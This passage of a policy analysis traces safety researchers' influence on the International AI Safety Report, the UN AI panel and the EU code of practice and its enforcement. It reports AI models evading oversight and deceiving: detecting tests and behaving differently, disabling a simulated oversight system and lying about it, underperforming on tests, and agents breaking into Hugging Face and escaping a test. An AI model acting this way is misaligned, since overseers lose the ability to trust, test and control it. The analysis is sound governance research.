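Both editions also involved well-known sceptics. Deborah Raji, who in 2023 had criticised Open Philanthropy's network in Washington, helped write the first. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who attack exaggerated claims about AI in their book *AI Snake Oil*, worked on both, Kapoor as a writer and Narayanan as a senior adviser. The second edition's informal reviewers included Helen Toner and Dan Hendrycks.

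The report's subjects moved closer to the safety researchers' concerns. The 2025 report had sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. The 2026 report dropped these to concentrate on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI's abilities, and left the broader concerns to others, including a new scientific panel at the United Nations. Bengio said the change followed extensive consultation and that the report is most useful where uncertainty is greatest. This division of labour is reasonable, but it is also what Raji and The Citizens had feared in 2023.

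### Loss of control, a year apart

Loss of control is the most disputed subject in the report. In January 2025, the International AI Safety Report defined it as a hypothetical future in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Some experts considered this implausible, some considered it likely, and others gave it a modest probability but thought it severe enough to deserve attention.

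Humans would lose control of an AI system only if it had abilities that let it undermine their control and it used them. The International AI Safety Report described agreement that existing systems weren't capable enough to do this.

The second point depends mostly on misalignment, meaning a tendency to act against the intentions of developers and users. The International AI Safety Report gave the example of a simple AI trained to pick up a coin in a video game. The coin was always in the same place, and the AI learned to go there. When the researchers moved the coin, the AI ignored it and went to the old spot. A far more capable system with a wrong goal would have a reason to resist correction, because most goals are harder to achieve after being switched off. Some mathematical models support this argument, but the report cautioned that key models unrealistically assume a system is equally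 likely to draw any of the possible lessons from its training.

Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that a year was too long to wait for the next edition, and they published two shorter updates in the autumn of 2025. In October, the *First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reported that some models could detect when researchers were testing them and change their behaviour. This undermines the tests, because a model that behaves well when tested may behave differently in use. Nearly all the evidence came from laboratories, and the update also cited research finding that these abilities weren't yet good enough to cause harm in practice.

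The *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), published in November, covered safeguards. It reported that skilled attackers given ten attempts could still get past a model's defences about half the time. The number of companies with a frontier safety framework, a document that sets out the tests and protections a company will apply as its models become more capable, had more than doubled within the year to at least 12.

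By February 2026 the evidence on loss of control had grown. In one laboratory experiment, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs". Some of the models disabled a simulated oversight system and then made false statements about it. Bengio and colleagues still concluded that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control, because the systems failed at long tasks and couldn't reliably copy themselves to new computers. But the length of task that AI agents could manage had been doubling about every seven months.

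They also added a third condition, the environment in which people use the system, including how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do. This is probably the most useful change for a minister, because governments can decide whether an AI agent may run part of a power grid even though they can't inspect the model's goals.

The second edition handles disagreement slightly better than the first. Both refer to "some experts" and "others", so readers never learn how many people hold each view. But the second traces the dispute to different expectations about what AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave and how people will use it, all of which researchers can study.

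Five months later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In September, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, analysed the breach in terms of a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. These are the second edition's three conditions in a different order. The resemblance is no surprise, since Bengio co-chairs the panel, but a way of thinking from the safety field was now in an official UN document.

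### Washington leaves

Thirty countries supported the first edition, in the sense that each nominated someone to its advisory panel. They included China and the United States, whose nominee, Saif Khan, worked at the Department of Commerce. Britain published the report on 29 January 2025, nine days after Donald Trump returned to office, so the American support came from the Biden administration.

For the second edition, the number of countries was 29, according to the abstract of Bengio's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Only the United States had left. The official announcement, PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, made the loss hard to notice by referring to "over 30 countries and international organisations". The total is 32 if the EU, the OECD and the UN are counted.

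Bengio confirmed the American refusal in TIME's *U.S. Withholds Support From Global AI Safety Report* (Booth, 2026). He said American officials had commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. The Department of Commerce didn't respond to questions, so the reason isn't public.

The stigma around effective altruism could have played a part. David Sacks had begun attacking effective altruists a few months earlier, and some of the report's writers worked for organisations he would have recognised. But no American official is on record connecting the report with the movement.

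General distrust of international agreements explains more. The United States left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026, and nobody blames effective altruists for that. A year earlier, it had refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration on AI, as Tech.co's *US and UK Fail To Sign AI Safety Declaration* reported. Britain also refused but still paid for Bengio's secretariat, so a government could dislike the declaration and value the report. Priorities also changed outside the United States. An essay in Lawfare describes how the G7, a group of rich democracies, had come to focus less on AI safety and more on prosperity.

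Even so, the administration does support some international statements on AI. In June 2026, at a summit it had organised, it persuaded 34 other countries to sign one in favour of growth. It seems to object to processes that others lead and to an agenda centred on risk.

The refusal is some evidence against the view that safety researchers' main problem in Washington is their association with effective altruism. If it were, a report led by a Turing Award winner, with government nominees and prominent sceptics involved, should have had a better chance of keeping American support, but it lost that support within a year.

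### Where governments have used it

Ministers have praised the report in forewords, which does not commit them to anything. There is less evidence that they have used it. In Britain, Peter Kyle relied on it in his letter to Parliament about the renamed AISI, but this created no new rule.

*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a discussion among policy experts in July 2026. According to the summary, the public reporting rules in SB 53, California's AI safety law, draw on the International AI Safety Report as well as on the state's own study of frontier AI. Participants also noted that the International AI Safety Report's three categories of risk (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk) appear in Chinese AI law.

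If both claims are right, the report has helped shape binding rules in the two countries that build most frontier AI, and in California it did so while the federal government was pulling out. But the participants spoke anonymously, and a category shared by the report and a law is weak evidence of influence without the law's wording. For example, the first edition of the International AI Safety Report warns that its "systemic risks", which include unemployment, differ from what the EU AI Act means by the term.

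India's foreword to the second edition is more specific than most official praise. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's information technology minister, picked out model testing, dangerous capability thresholds and the "if-then" safety commitments that go with them, all recognisably safety researchers' ideas. He also wrote that safety in India and other developing countries is closely tied to inclusion, and he asked for fair access to data and computing power.

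Some influence travels with people instead of documents. Bengio, for instance, also helped to draft the EU's code of practice.

### The UN panel and the Geneva dialogue

The UN General Assembly set up its own scientific panel on AI in August 2025. It has 40 members from all regions of the world, and its co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. The panel covers much broader subjects than the International AI Safety Report. It published its preliminary findings on 1 July 2026, and Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) listed seven areas they covered, including the economy, human rights, culture and child safety.

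Governments discussed the findings in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. No earlier international forum on AI had given all 193 UN member states a seat. The United States sent an adviser from the White House science office, who emphasised growth and adoption.

The consultations before the meeting show how far governments are from sharing safety researchers' priorities. They drew more than 1,500 written submissions, and most kinds of contributor ranked safety first. Tanner and colleagues report that only governments gave top priority to capacity-building, which means helping countries develop and use AI themselves. That choice is understandable for a country with few data centres, but it means that adding governments to a forum doesn't automatically add support for rules on frontier AI.

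The panel's independence was disputed almost immediately. That July, Virginia Dignum co-wrote an article titled *The UN scientific panel on AI's preliminary report does not establish its independence*. In 2019, she had threatened to leave the EU's expert group over its section on long-term risks.

In July the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI was planning short briefs on the environment, child safety and how well different forms of regulation work. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach two weeks later, and the panel's first brief, published in September, was *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The panel accepted that the immediate lesson was about basic cybersecurity, but it was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal their actions. It did not predict a severe loss of control. Safety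 researchers clearly gained attention, largely because of the breach.

### Evidence without advice

A government can welcome a report that recommends nothing and then ignore it. Bengio's International AI Safety Report, for example, accurately described the frontier safety frameworks, but that did nothing to hold them together. In February 2026 the report recorded their spread as progress, while noting that most such measures were voluntary. In July, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported on a study by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk. The study found that the largest companies had weakened key commitments before governments had anything durable to replace them.

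Bengio and Ressa left recommendations out of the UN panel's work too, arguing that they would politicise its evidence. This is a good argument for any body that needs China, Saudi Arabia and the Netherlands to accept the same facts, because once a report recommends licensing, everyone who opposes licensing has a reason to attack the science. The argument is less convincing if the aim is to keep US support, since the United States abandoned a report that made no recommendations.

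Advice also wouldn't solve the timing problem that Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work. Waiting for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm, though clear evidence can at least shorten the wait.

Bengio gives advice under his own name instead. In *AI Is at a Turning Point* (Bengio, 2026), he called the summer's incidents "a real-world preview of what it looks like to lose control of AI". Later that month, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he said the leading companies admitted to catastrophic risks but offered "no convincing technical solutions", and he urged members to act now. Readers may reasonably wonder whether someone with such firm views can summarise both sides fairly. The published reports are more guarded than his speeches, which suggests that his colleagues and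 the review process restrain him.

### The five questions

| Question | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Do safety researchers hold posts or advisory seats? | Yes; Bengio is chair and AISI helps to run the secretariat | Yes; Bengio is one of two chairs |
| Do they write the text? | Yes, alongside many other academics, and governments have no veto | In part, with members from many fields |
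| Do their ideas appear in it? | Yes: loss of control, capability thresholds and independent testing | Yes, most clearly in the brief on the Hugging Face breach |
| Does it bind anyone? | No | No |
| Does it survive? | So far, without the United States | Too early to judge |

The report has outlasted a change of governing party in Britain, but it still depends on British support, since AISI was helping to run the secretariat as of February 2026. The UN panel has a firmer legal basis but a term of only three years. The General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session of the dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

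## Who wrote the EU code of practice, and whose ideas are in it?

While Yoshua Bengio was leading a non-binding report, he was also helping to write the EU's code of practice, which sets out how companies that make general-purpose AI models can comply with the EU AI Act. The European Commission published the code on 10 July 2025. Companies can refuse to sign it, but they must still comply with the Act if they want to sell in Europe.

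Nine independent experts led the drafting of the safety and security chapter. At least five of them had worked for AI safety organisations or led AI safety projects. The chapter requires companies to check their models for loss of control. Six years earlier, the Commission's expert group on AI had cut its discussion of long-term risks to a footnote.

### How general-purpose models got into the Act

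The Commission's original proposal of 2021 sorted AI by what people use it for. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023), the proposal would have banned some applications, set stricter rules for risky ones, and set few or none for the rest. A model that can write code, draft letters and answer medical questions has no single use, so it was unclear which category it belonged in.

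In May 2022, before ChatGPT existed, the Future of Life Institute was asking the EU to make the AI Act cover general-purpose systems by default. Open Future's *Future of Life Institute’s paper on GPAI* (2022) summarises the institute's case. The institute argued that these systems are software, so they can spread into new areas much faster than the EU can pass laws. It also argued that if the law ignored the developer, European companies that built products on a model would unfairly carry all the responsibility for its safety. A longer paper by the Future of Life Institute (2022) cited ALLAI, an organisation that works on responsible AI, for the same point.

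The argument about fairness doesn't depend on the risk of catastrophe, and it attracted people who weren't much concerned with that risk. In October 2022, ten organisations, including the digital rights groups EDRi, Access Now and Bits of Freedom, signed an open letter asking for duties on the developers of general-purpose AI (Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022)). The AI Now Institute, a critic of the focus on existential risk, published a brief against exempting these models, which it wrote with Timnit Gebru and others and which more than 50 signatories backed. Safety researchers can't take sole credit for the rules, because in 2022 and 2023 their usual critics wanted much the same clause.

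In July 2023 the Future of Life Institute (2023) also asked for an "AI Office" that would talk to developers about their planned releases. The institute wanted the office to be a new EU agency, but the EU set it up inside the Commission.

### The OpenAI crisis, seen from Brussels

By autumn 2023 the three EU institutions were negotiating the final text. Spain, which chaired the talks among member states, favoured stricter requirements for more powerful models. In November Germany, France and Italy objected. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) attributed their change of mind to pressure from their own AI companies. Euractiv (2023), which saw the three governments' paper, reported that they wanted codes of conduct with no penalties at first. The Commission offered a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the rules. The Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* called voluntary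 codes "weak substitutes for mandatory regulation".

In the middle of this argument, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman. The press in the United States treated the firing as a second scandal for effective altruism. Brando Benifei, one of the two members of the European Parliament leading the negotiations, concluded instead that "we cannot rely on voluntary agreements brokered by visionary leaders." Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch minister for digitalisation, thought the affair showed the danger of depending on a few influential companies. Neither mentioned effective altruism in the remarks quoted in Fortune's *Sam Altman’s ouster brings EU regulatory debates into the limelight* (2023). The think tank CEPA even suggested that negotiators might cite the board as proof that people inside OpenAI shared their fears.

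The same event therefore hurt safety researchers in one capital and gave their allies an argument in another. It is hard to know how much that argument mattered, since Benifei already wanted binding rules.

The negotiators reached a deal in December, about three weeks after the firing, and kept the tiers. Every provider of a general-purpose model has duties on documentation and copyright, with some exceptions for open-source models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure (CSET, 2025). The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread widely. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (the basic steps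 of computer arithmetic), which is roughly the scale of GPT-4.

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying in Brussels, considers the deal a defeat. It argues that the companies got most of the binding duties weakened and the important safeguards left to a voluntary code. This seems partly right. The duties are binding, but a phrase like "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" is so broad that the people who wrote the code would decide much of what it meant in practice.

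### The nine drafters

The AI Office opened the drafting on 30 September 2024 with an online meeting of nearly 1,000 people from companies, universities and campaign groups. It had already received almost 430 written submissions. The participants split into four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on systemic risk. The office had chosen independent chairs and vice-chairs from the applicants, and they turned the comments into text. They published drafts in November and December 2024 and March 2025, and the final version in July, more than two months after the legal deadline.

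The chairs and vice-chairs of the three groups on systemic risk wrote what became the Safety and Security chapter. IEU Monitoring (2024) reprints the Commission's announcement of their names and posts:

| Name and role | Post in September 2024 | Tie to AI safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Matthias Samwald, chair, risk assessment | Associate professor, Medical University of Vienna | No organisation listed |
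| Marta Ziosi, vice-chair | Postdoctoral researcher, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Studies standards for frontier AI, at a university |
| Alexander Zacherl, vice-chair | Independent systems designer | Helped to build AISI's technical research team |
| Yoshua Bengio, chair, risk mitigation | Professor, Université de Montréal; scientific director of Mila | Leads the International AI Safety Report |
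| Daniel Privitera, vice-chair | Director, KIRA Center, Berlin | KIRA; lead writer of the same report |
| Nitarshan Rajkumar, vice-chair | PhD candidate, University of Cambridge | Co-founded AISI while advising a British minister |
| Marietje Schaake, chair, company governance | Fellow, Stanford University; former member of the European Parliament | No organisation listed |
| Markus Anderljung, vice-chair | Adjunct fellow, Center for a New American Security | Centre for the Governance of AI |
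| Anka Reuel, vice-chair | PhD candidate, Stanford University | Studies technical AI governance, at a university |

Zacherl, Bengio, Privitera, Rajkumar and Anderljung each have a documented tie to a safety organisation or project. The announcement listed the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) among Anderljung's past posts, but a speaker who worked on the drafts introduced him as "from GovAI" in August 2025. Anderljung is weakly linked to effective altruism because the centre has received grants from Open Philanthropy. The announcement doesn't tie the other four to effective altruism, but its biographies are short and leave a lot out.

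Two of the nine had helped set up AISI and were now writing rules for a regulator with the legal powers that AISI lacks.

The Commission said it had chosen for expertise, independence, geographical diversity and gender balance. Expertise probably explains most of its choices. Siméon Campos, who founded SaferAI, which rates companies' safety policies, pointed out that few people know much about frontier AI and even fewer know how to manage its risks (Campos (2025), in *The EU Code of Practice*). Most people who can say how to test a model for dangerous abilities come from AI companies or the safety field, and the AI Office could hardly ask the companies to write their own rules.

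### What a company has to do

The chapter, reproduced online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, contains ten commitments. A company that signs must first write a safety framework for its models, give the AI Office an unredacted copy, and review the framework at least once a year. It must also estimate when it will build a model more dangerous than any it has now.

For each model the company must then consider four risks:

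- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks;
- loss of control;
- large-scale cyber attacks;
- harmful manipulation of large groups or of people who make important decisions.

For each of the four, the company defines risk tiers in advance. Each tier is a measurable level of ability, and at least one must be above what the model can do now. The company decides which tiers are acceptable and leaves a safety margin for errors in its tests. If the risk isn't acceptable, it must add safeguards and assess the model again before going ahead. If necessary, it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model.

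The tests must be at least state of the art. Testers must try as hard as a real attacker would to bring out dangerous abilities, and must guard against models that deliberately do badly when they detect a test. The drafters suggest at least 20 working days for most evaluations. A minimum is useful because a company racing to release a model has a strong incentive to cut testing short.

Independent evaluators also have to test the model. A company can skip this if the model is no more dangerous than one that has already been through the process, or if the company searched early and found nobody qualified. After release, it has to give some independent researchers free access, including to a version with the fewest safeguards. It can't punish them for what they publish, and it can normally delay publication by no more than 30 working days.

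The company must also protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, because anyone who steals them can run the model without safeguards. It must report serious incidents to the AI Office. The deadline is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a major security breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. A breach includes a model copying its own weights out of the company.

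### Where the framework and the security rules came from

AI companies had been writing safety frameworks for almost two years when the code appeared. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December. At the Seoul summit in 2024, other developers promised similar frameworks. Soder and Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, find that the code's framework mirrors these policies but is more specific. They think the drafters were adding legal weight to norms that most governments and companies already accepted.

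The code does go further than the companies' own policies in places. Henry Papadatos, who commented on the drafts, compared the two in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). No company's policy fully covered all four risks. Anthropic's didn't deal with manipulation, and Meta's left out loss of control. Companies also tended to measure only what a model can do, while the code requires them to estimate how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. In Campos's example, a company might have to estimate a 1–10% chance that somebody misuses the model to kill more than a thousand people. He suspects that some companies already make such estimates and keep them private because they would look terrible in public.

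The security duty has a different origin, RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which examines how well an AI company would have to protect itself against different kinds of thief. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. They listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from guessing passwords to armed break-ins, and scored how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the best-funded state agencies. Then they set five security levels, one for each class, and assigned each defence to the lowest level at which the attackers could plausibly use the method it stops.

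The code's drafters mention this RAND report by name as an example of relevant guidance. The code requires a company to be able to resist an outside attack by about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on it. Campos considers this essentially RAND's third level, which means safe from everyone except states. The code also covers insiders, and it counts an AI model that tries to escape or to sabotage its own training as an insider. This is stricter than some companies' own rules. According to Campos, Anthropic removed insider threats from its standard about ten days before it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025. He suspects the company had found them harder to guard against than it expected.

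Several people involved in the American arguments over effective altruism helped with RAND's report. Jeff Alstott, who had circulated a licensing proposal in Washington in 2023, was one of its researchers. In the acknowledgements, the researchers thank Paul Christiano, Jade Leung and Geoffrey Irving for their insights, and RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, and Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky for help with editing, reviewing or strategy. RAND paid for the work with gifts from supporters it doesn't name. Open Philanthropy had funded RAND the year before, but it isn't known whether that money went into the report.

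A critic in Washington would have recognised those names at once, but European regulators came to use the report as a reference. In the industry papers that became public, lobbyists objected to cost and legal scope, and the passages quoted from those papers don't mention effective altruism.

### What changed between the drafts

Rights groups lost the most during the drafting. The second draft divided risks into systemic ones, which every company would have to assess, and an optional list of "additional risks for consideration". Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with the German group LobbyControl, describes confidential papers in which Google and Microsoft asked, in identical wording, for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to move to the optional list. The third draft listed it as optional.

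This doesn't prove that the lobbying caused the change. The drafters were also working with a law that limits systemic risks to those specific to the most advanced models, and simpler algorithms can discriminate too. But the suspicion is reasonable, because two of the richest companies in the world asked for a particular edit and got it within months.

Eight current and former members of the European Parliament protested to the Commission in a letter, calling it "dangerous, undemocratic" to use a code to narrow what lawmakers had agreed in a law (ANSA (2025)). Benifei, one of the critics, met the AI Office and left hopeful that it would reverse the changes (Fortune (2025)).

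The final text made a small concession. Discrimination did not return to the list of four, but companies must also look for other systemic risks, drawing on a list of examples that includes discrimination, privacy, the environment and democratic processes. They must also report any breach of fundamental rights as a serious incident. The weakness is that the company judges whether a risk is specific to advanced abilities. A firm whose model treats job applicants unfairly could answer that less advanced models do so too, and take no further action.

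The final code is close to what AlgorithmWatch feared when it criticised longtermists' influence. Companies must always assess the risk of loss of control, but they have to assess discrimination only under certain conditions. Safety researchers drafted the code, but the evidence in the lobbying papers suggests that the companies were responsible for this difference. Google and Microsoft had a commercial interest in taking discrimination off the list of compulsory risks, since people can already document it and sue over it.

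Safety researchers got much of what they wanted, with conditions. Pulse Z reports that during the drafting, a group including the computer scientist Stuart Russell demanded compulsory independent checks, more time to examine risky systems, clear thresholds beyond which a model is too dangerous to use, and ways to deal with unforeseen risks. The final code requires independent checks, with two exceptions. It gives 20 days as an example of an appropriate time for examining a system, so a company could argue for fewer. Companies also have to run open-ended tests that look for unexpected behaviour.

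The biggest concession is that the code requires thresholds but lets each company set its own. A company can choose a generous threshold, provided it writes it down before it knows how its model performs. Papadatos contrasts this with aviation, where the US regulator tolerates less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours and airlines cannot choose a different number. He accepts that nobody yet knows enough about AI to set such a number for every risk.

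Earlier drafts also had provisions to protect whistleblowers, but the final text mostly relies on an existing EU directive, which Soder and Prović doubt would protect an employee in California. Companies have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to deal with a systemic risk. CSET regretted that this leaves outsiders with little to examine. And because the Act covers only models that companies put on the European market, the code doesn't apply to a model that a company trains and uses purely for its own research. Papadatos considers this a crucial gap in protection against loss of control, but the drafters couldn't have closed it because the limit is in the Act itself.

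The chairs described the text as the product of "difficult trade-offs". In a statement published with it, they asked the Commission for a special channel for whistleblowers and for regular updates to the code. They also wanted the rules to cover fewer companies, because they had written the chapter for between five and 15 providers and worried that the Act's computing threshold would soon cover hundreds of models. Soder and Prović report that about 33 had already passed it by July 2025. The American charge of regulatory capture doesn't fit this well, since the chairs were asking the regulator to exempt small competitors.

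### Who had access to the drafters

The companies that build general-purpose models had meetings with the chairs that nobody else could attend. The European Commission explained in *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) that the code is addressed to these companies. That reason is partly fair, since a drafter who never talks to engineers is likely to write rules that companies can't follow. Campos, who was pleased with the outcome, counted more than ten such workshops. He also noted that METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, and RAND took part in the wider process.

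Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl found that other participants had much less chance to contribute. In the large online meetings, they couldn't unmute themselves or write in a chat. They could submit questions beforehand, vote on them, and react to speakers with emojis. The European Commission had promised to be transparent about the company workshops, for instance by sharing the minutes with everyone, but participants told the investigators that they never received them. Campaign groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, and one group recalled officials saying that only minor changes were still possible.

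The investigators also looked at the three firms that helped the AI Office run the process. Wavestone won a "Microsoft Partner of the Year Award" while working on the code. Intellera belonged to Accenture, a partner of several American model providers. The think tank CEPS had Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying members. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties aren't automatically a conflict of interest but could compromise the firms. Insiders described the firms' work as organising meetings and summarising comments. That work was more important than it sounds, because hundreds of organisations were commenting and a few people had to read everything. In June 2025 the two groups took the matter to the European Ombudswoman (Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025)).

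Google made the opposite complaint, telling the Commission that model developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". Developers were outnumbered, but the complaint was misleading about how much access they had.

People from safety organisations were among the critics too. Amin Oueslati of The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, wrote with Paul Nemitz, a former director at the Commission, that a few American companies had received private meetings and exclusive access to the latest text as the process was ending. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) argued that the Commission had made signatures the measure of success, so a company could demand changes by threatening not to sign. They added that the Commission could give the code legal force without any signatures. The incentive they describe is real, though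 they don't say how they knew about the exclusive access.

The US Mission to the EU also pressed the Commission, sending it a letter against the code in April 2025 (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*).

The companies fought some chapters harder than others. A non-profit representative who followed the talks told the investigators that the industry had resisted outside evaluation, but that this was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". By the third draft, a duty to check whether outside datasets were lawful had become a duty to make "reasonable efforts" to obtain information. Safety researchers may have done well partly because the companies were focused on copyright, where a strict rule might have deprived them of training data, whereas outside evaluation takes some time and causes some embarrassment.

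### Who signed

In early September 2026, the official list of signatories in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) included 21 companies that had signed the whole code, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright.

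Meta still hadn't signed the code more than a year after its publication. It had announced in February 2025 that it wouldn't sign, five months before the text was final, and had called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper. None of the large Chinese developers, such as Alibaba or Moonshot, had signed either, although their models are popular with businesses around the world.

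A company that refuses to sign still has to obey the Act, and has to persuade the AI Office that its own methods are as good as the code's. Signing was easier for most large developers, especially as the code resembled policies they already had. The list of signatories is therefore weaker evidence of safety researchers' power than it first appears. xAI's choice is stronger evidence, because it accepted the chapter that Bengio and his colleagues wrote but turned down the two about documentation and copyright.

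### Posts, authorship and ideas

Safety researchers did as well in Brussels as in London on the first of the five questions about influence. They held at least five of the nine posts that mattered for the Safety and Security chapter, and the AI Office appointed them almost two years after FTX collapsed.

The chairs of 2024 also wrote the text, which is rarer. Thomas Metzinger's expert group had needed consensus, but the chairs only had to take comments into account. It isn't public who asked for the last changes after the final round of comments closed in March 2025, while some companies reportedly had access to the text.

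The chapter contains all three ideas that mark a policy as the work of safety researchers. Loss of control is one of four risks that companies must assess, whether a model may go ahead depends on capability thresholds, and outsiders must test the model. The chapter also prescribes much of what a company's framework must contain, while California's SB 53 mainly requires companies to have a framework and follow it.

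The drafters finished the code a year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the events of summer 2026 can't explain any of this. But they also finished three months before David Sacks began his public campaign against effective altruists. When American officials objected to the code in the spring of 2025, they called it too burdensome, and nobody in the White House had yet made an issue of who was writing it.

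## Do safety researchers have a say in how the EU rules are enforced?

Safety researchers have some influence over how the European Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. Those duties took effect in August 2025, but the office couldn't punish companies that ignored them until 2 August 2026. At least ten of the 60 outside experts who advise the office have led or worked for AI safety organisations, and the experts helped write the questions it sent to OpenAI and Anthropic after the summer's break-ins. So far, the office has not publicly gone beyond asking questions.

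### What changed on 2 August

Until August the office depended on the companies' goodwill, as Britain's AISI still does, but it received less cooperation than AISI. AISI evaluated Anthropic's Mythos in April 2026, while EU officials were still asking to see the model. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that Anthropic declined to discuss Mythos with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cyber security agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that the Commission would make sure it got access, if needed, once its powers began.

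The office can now take these steps against any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based:

- It can demand information. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* explains that if a company ignores the first request, the Commission can send another, and a company that ignores that one risks a fine.
- It can evaluate the model, or ask independent experts to do so.
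- It can require the company to reduce a risk.
- It can restrict the model's sale in the EU, withdraw it or recall it.
- It can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Losing the European market could cost a company more than a fine. But in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, points out a weakness in this threat. A company can answer that it has fixed the problem, or that it has shut the model down and now uses a different one. Pandit would rather the office prevent the next incident, for instance by keeping a model off the internet until the company has solved its safety problems.

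### From August to November

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Most of the companies had to explain how they complied with copyright rules, and those with the most advanced models got extra questions about systemic risk. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, describes the supervision before August as very cooperative and sees the requests as a sign that the office now expects companies to be ready (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

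Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told Euractiv that the Commission's safety questions covered how companies stop humans or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. All three subjects come from the Safety and Security chapter of the code. The question about theft by AI especially suggests safety researchers' influence, because few people outside their field would have thought to ask whether a model might steal itself.

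The Commission's tone hardened on 11 September, when Regnier told the companies to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had never before mentioned a recall in connection with particular incidents.

The news agency dpa-AFX reported in *KI-Angriffe* (2026) that by 9 October the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the attacks by their agents. Both companies had already handed over some documents voluntarily, but Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the EU AI Office found these insufficient. In November the Commission asked for further information, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response.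 According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

No fine or market restriction under these powers is publicly known. That November, three campaign groups and several researchers, including Stuart Russell, asked EU leaders to follow up the requests with evaluations, removal from the market and fines. Their appeal suggests that the office had not yet taken such steps.

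At least one breach looks fairly easy to prove, though four months is a short time for a regulator. Soares reports that the Commission has admitted OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a library of shared software. The incident happened before the office had its powers, which may explain some of the office's caution.

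### Does the Act cover a model that nobody has released?

The office also faces a legal problem, because the AI Act is product law and most of its rules concern things that companies put on the market. But OpenAI's system attacked Hugging Face during a test. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the investigation as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape in this way. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether it does.

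The Commission says the safety duties apply throughout a model's life, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on this, and that using the powers on unreleased models "raises complex interpretive questions".

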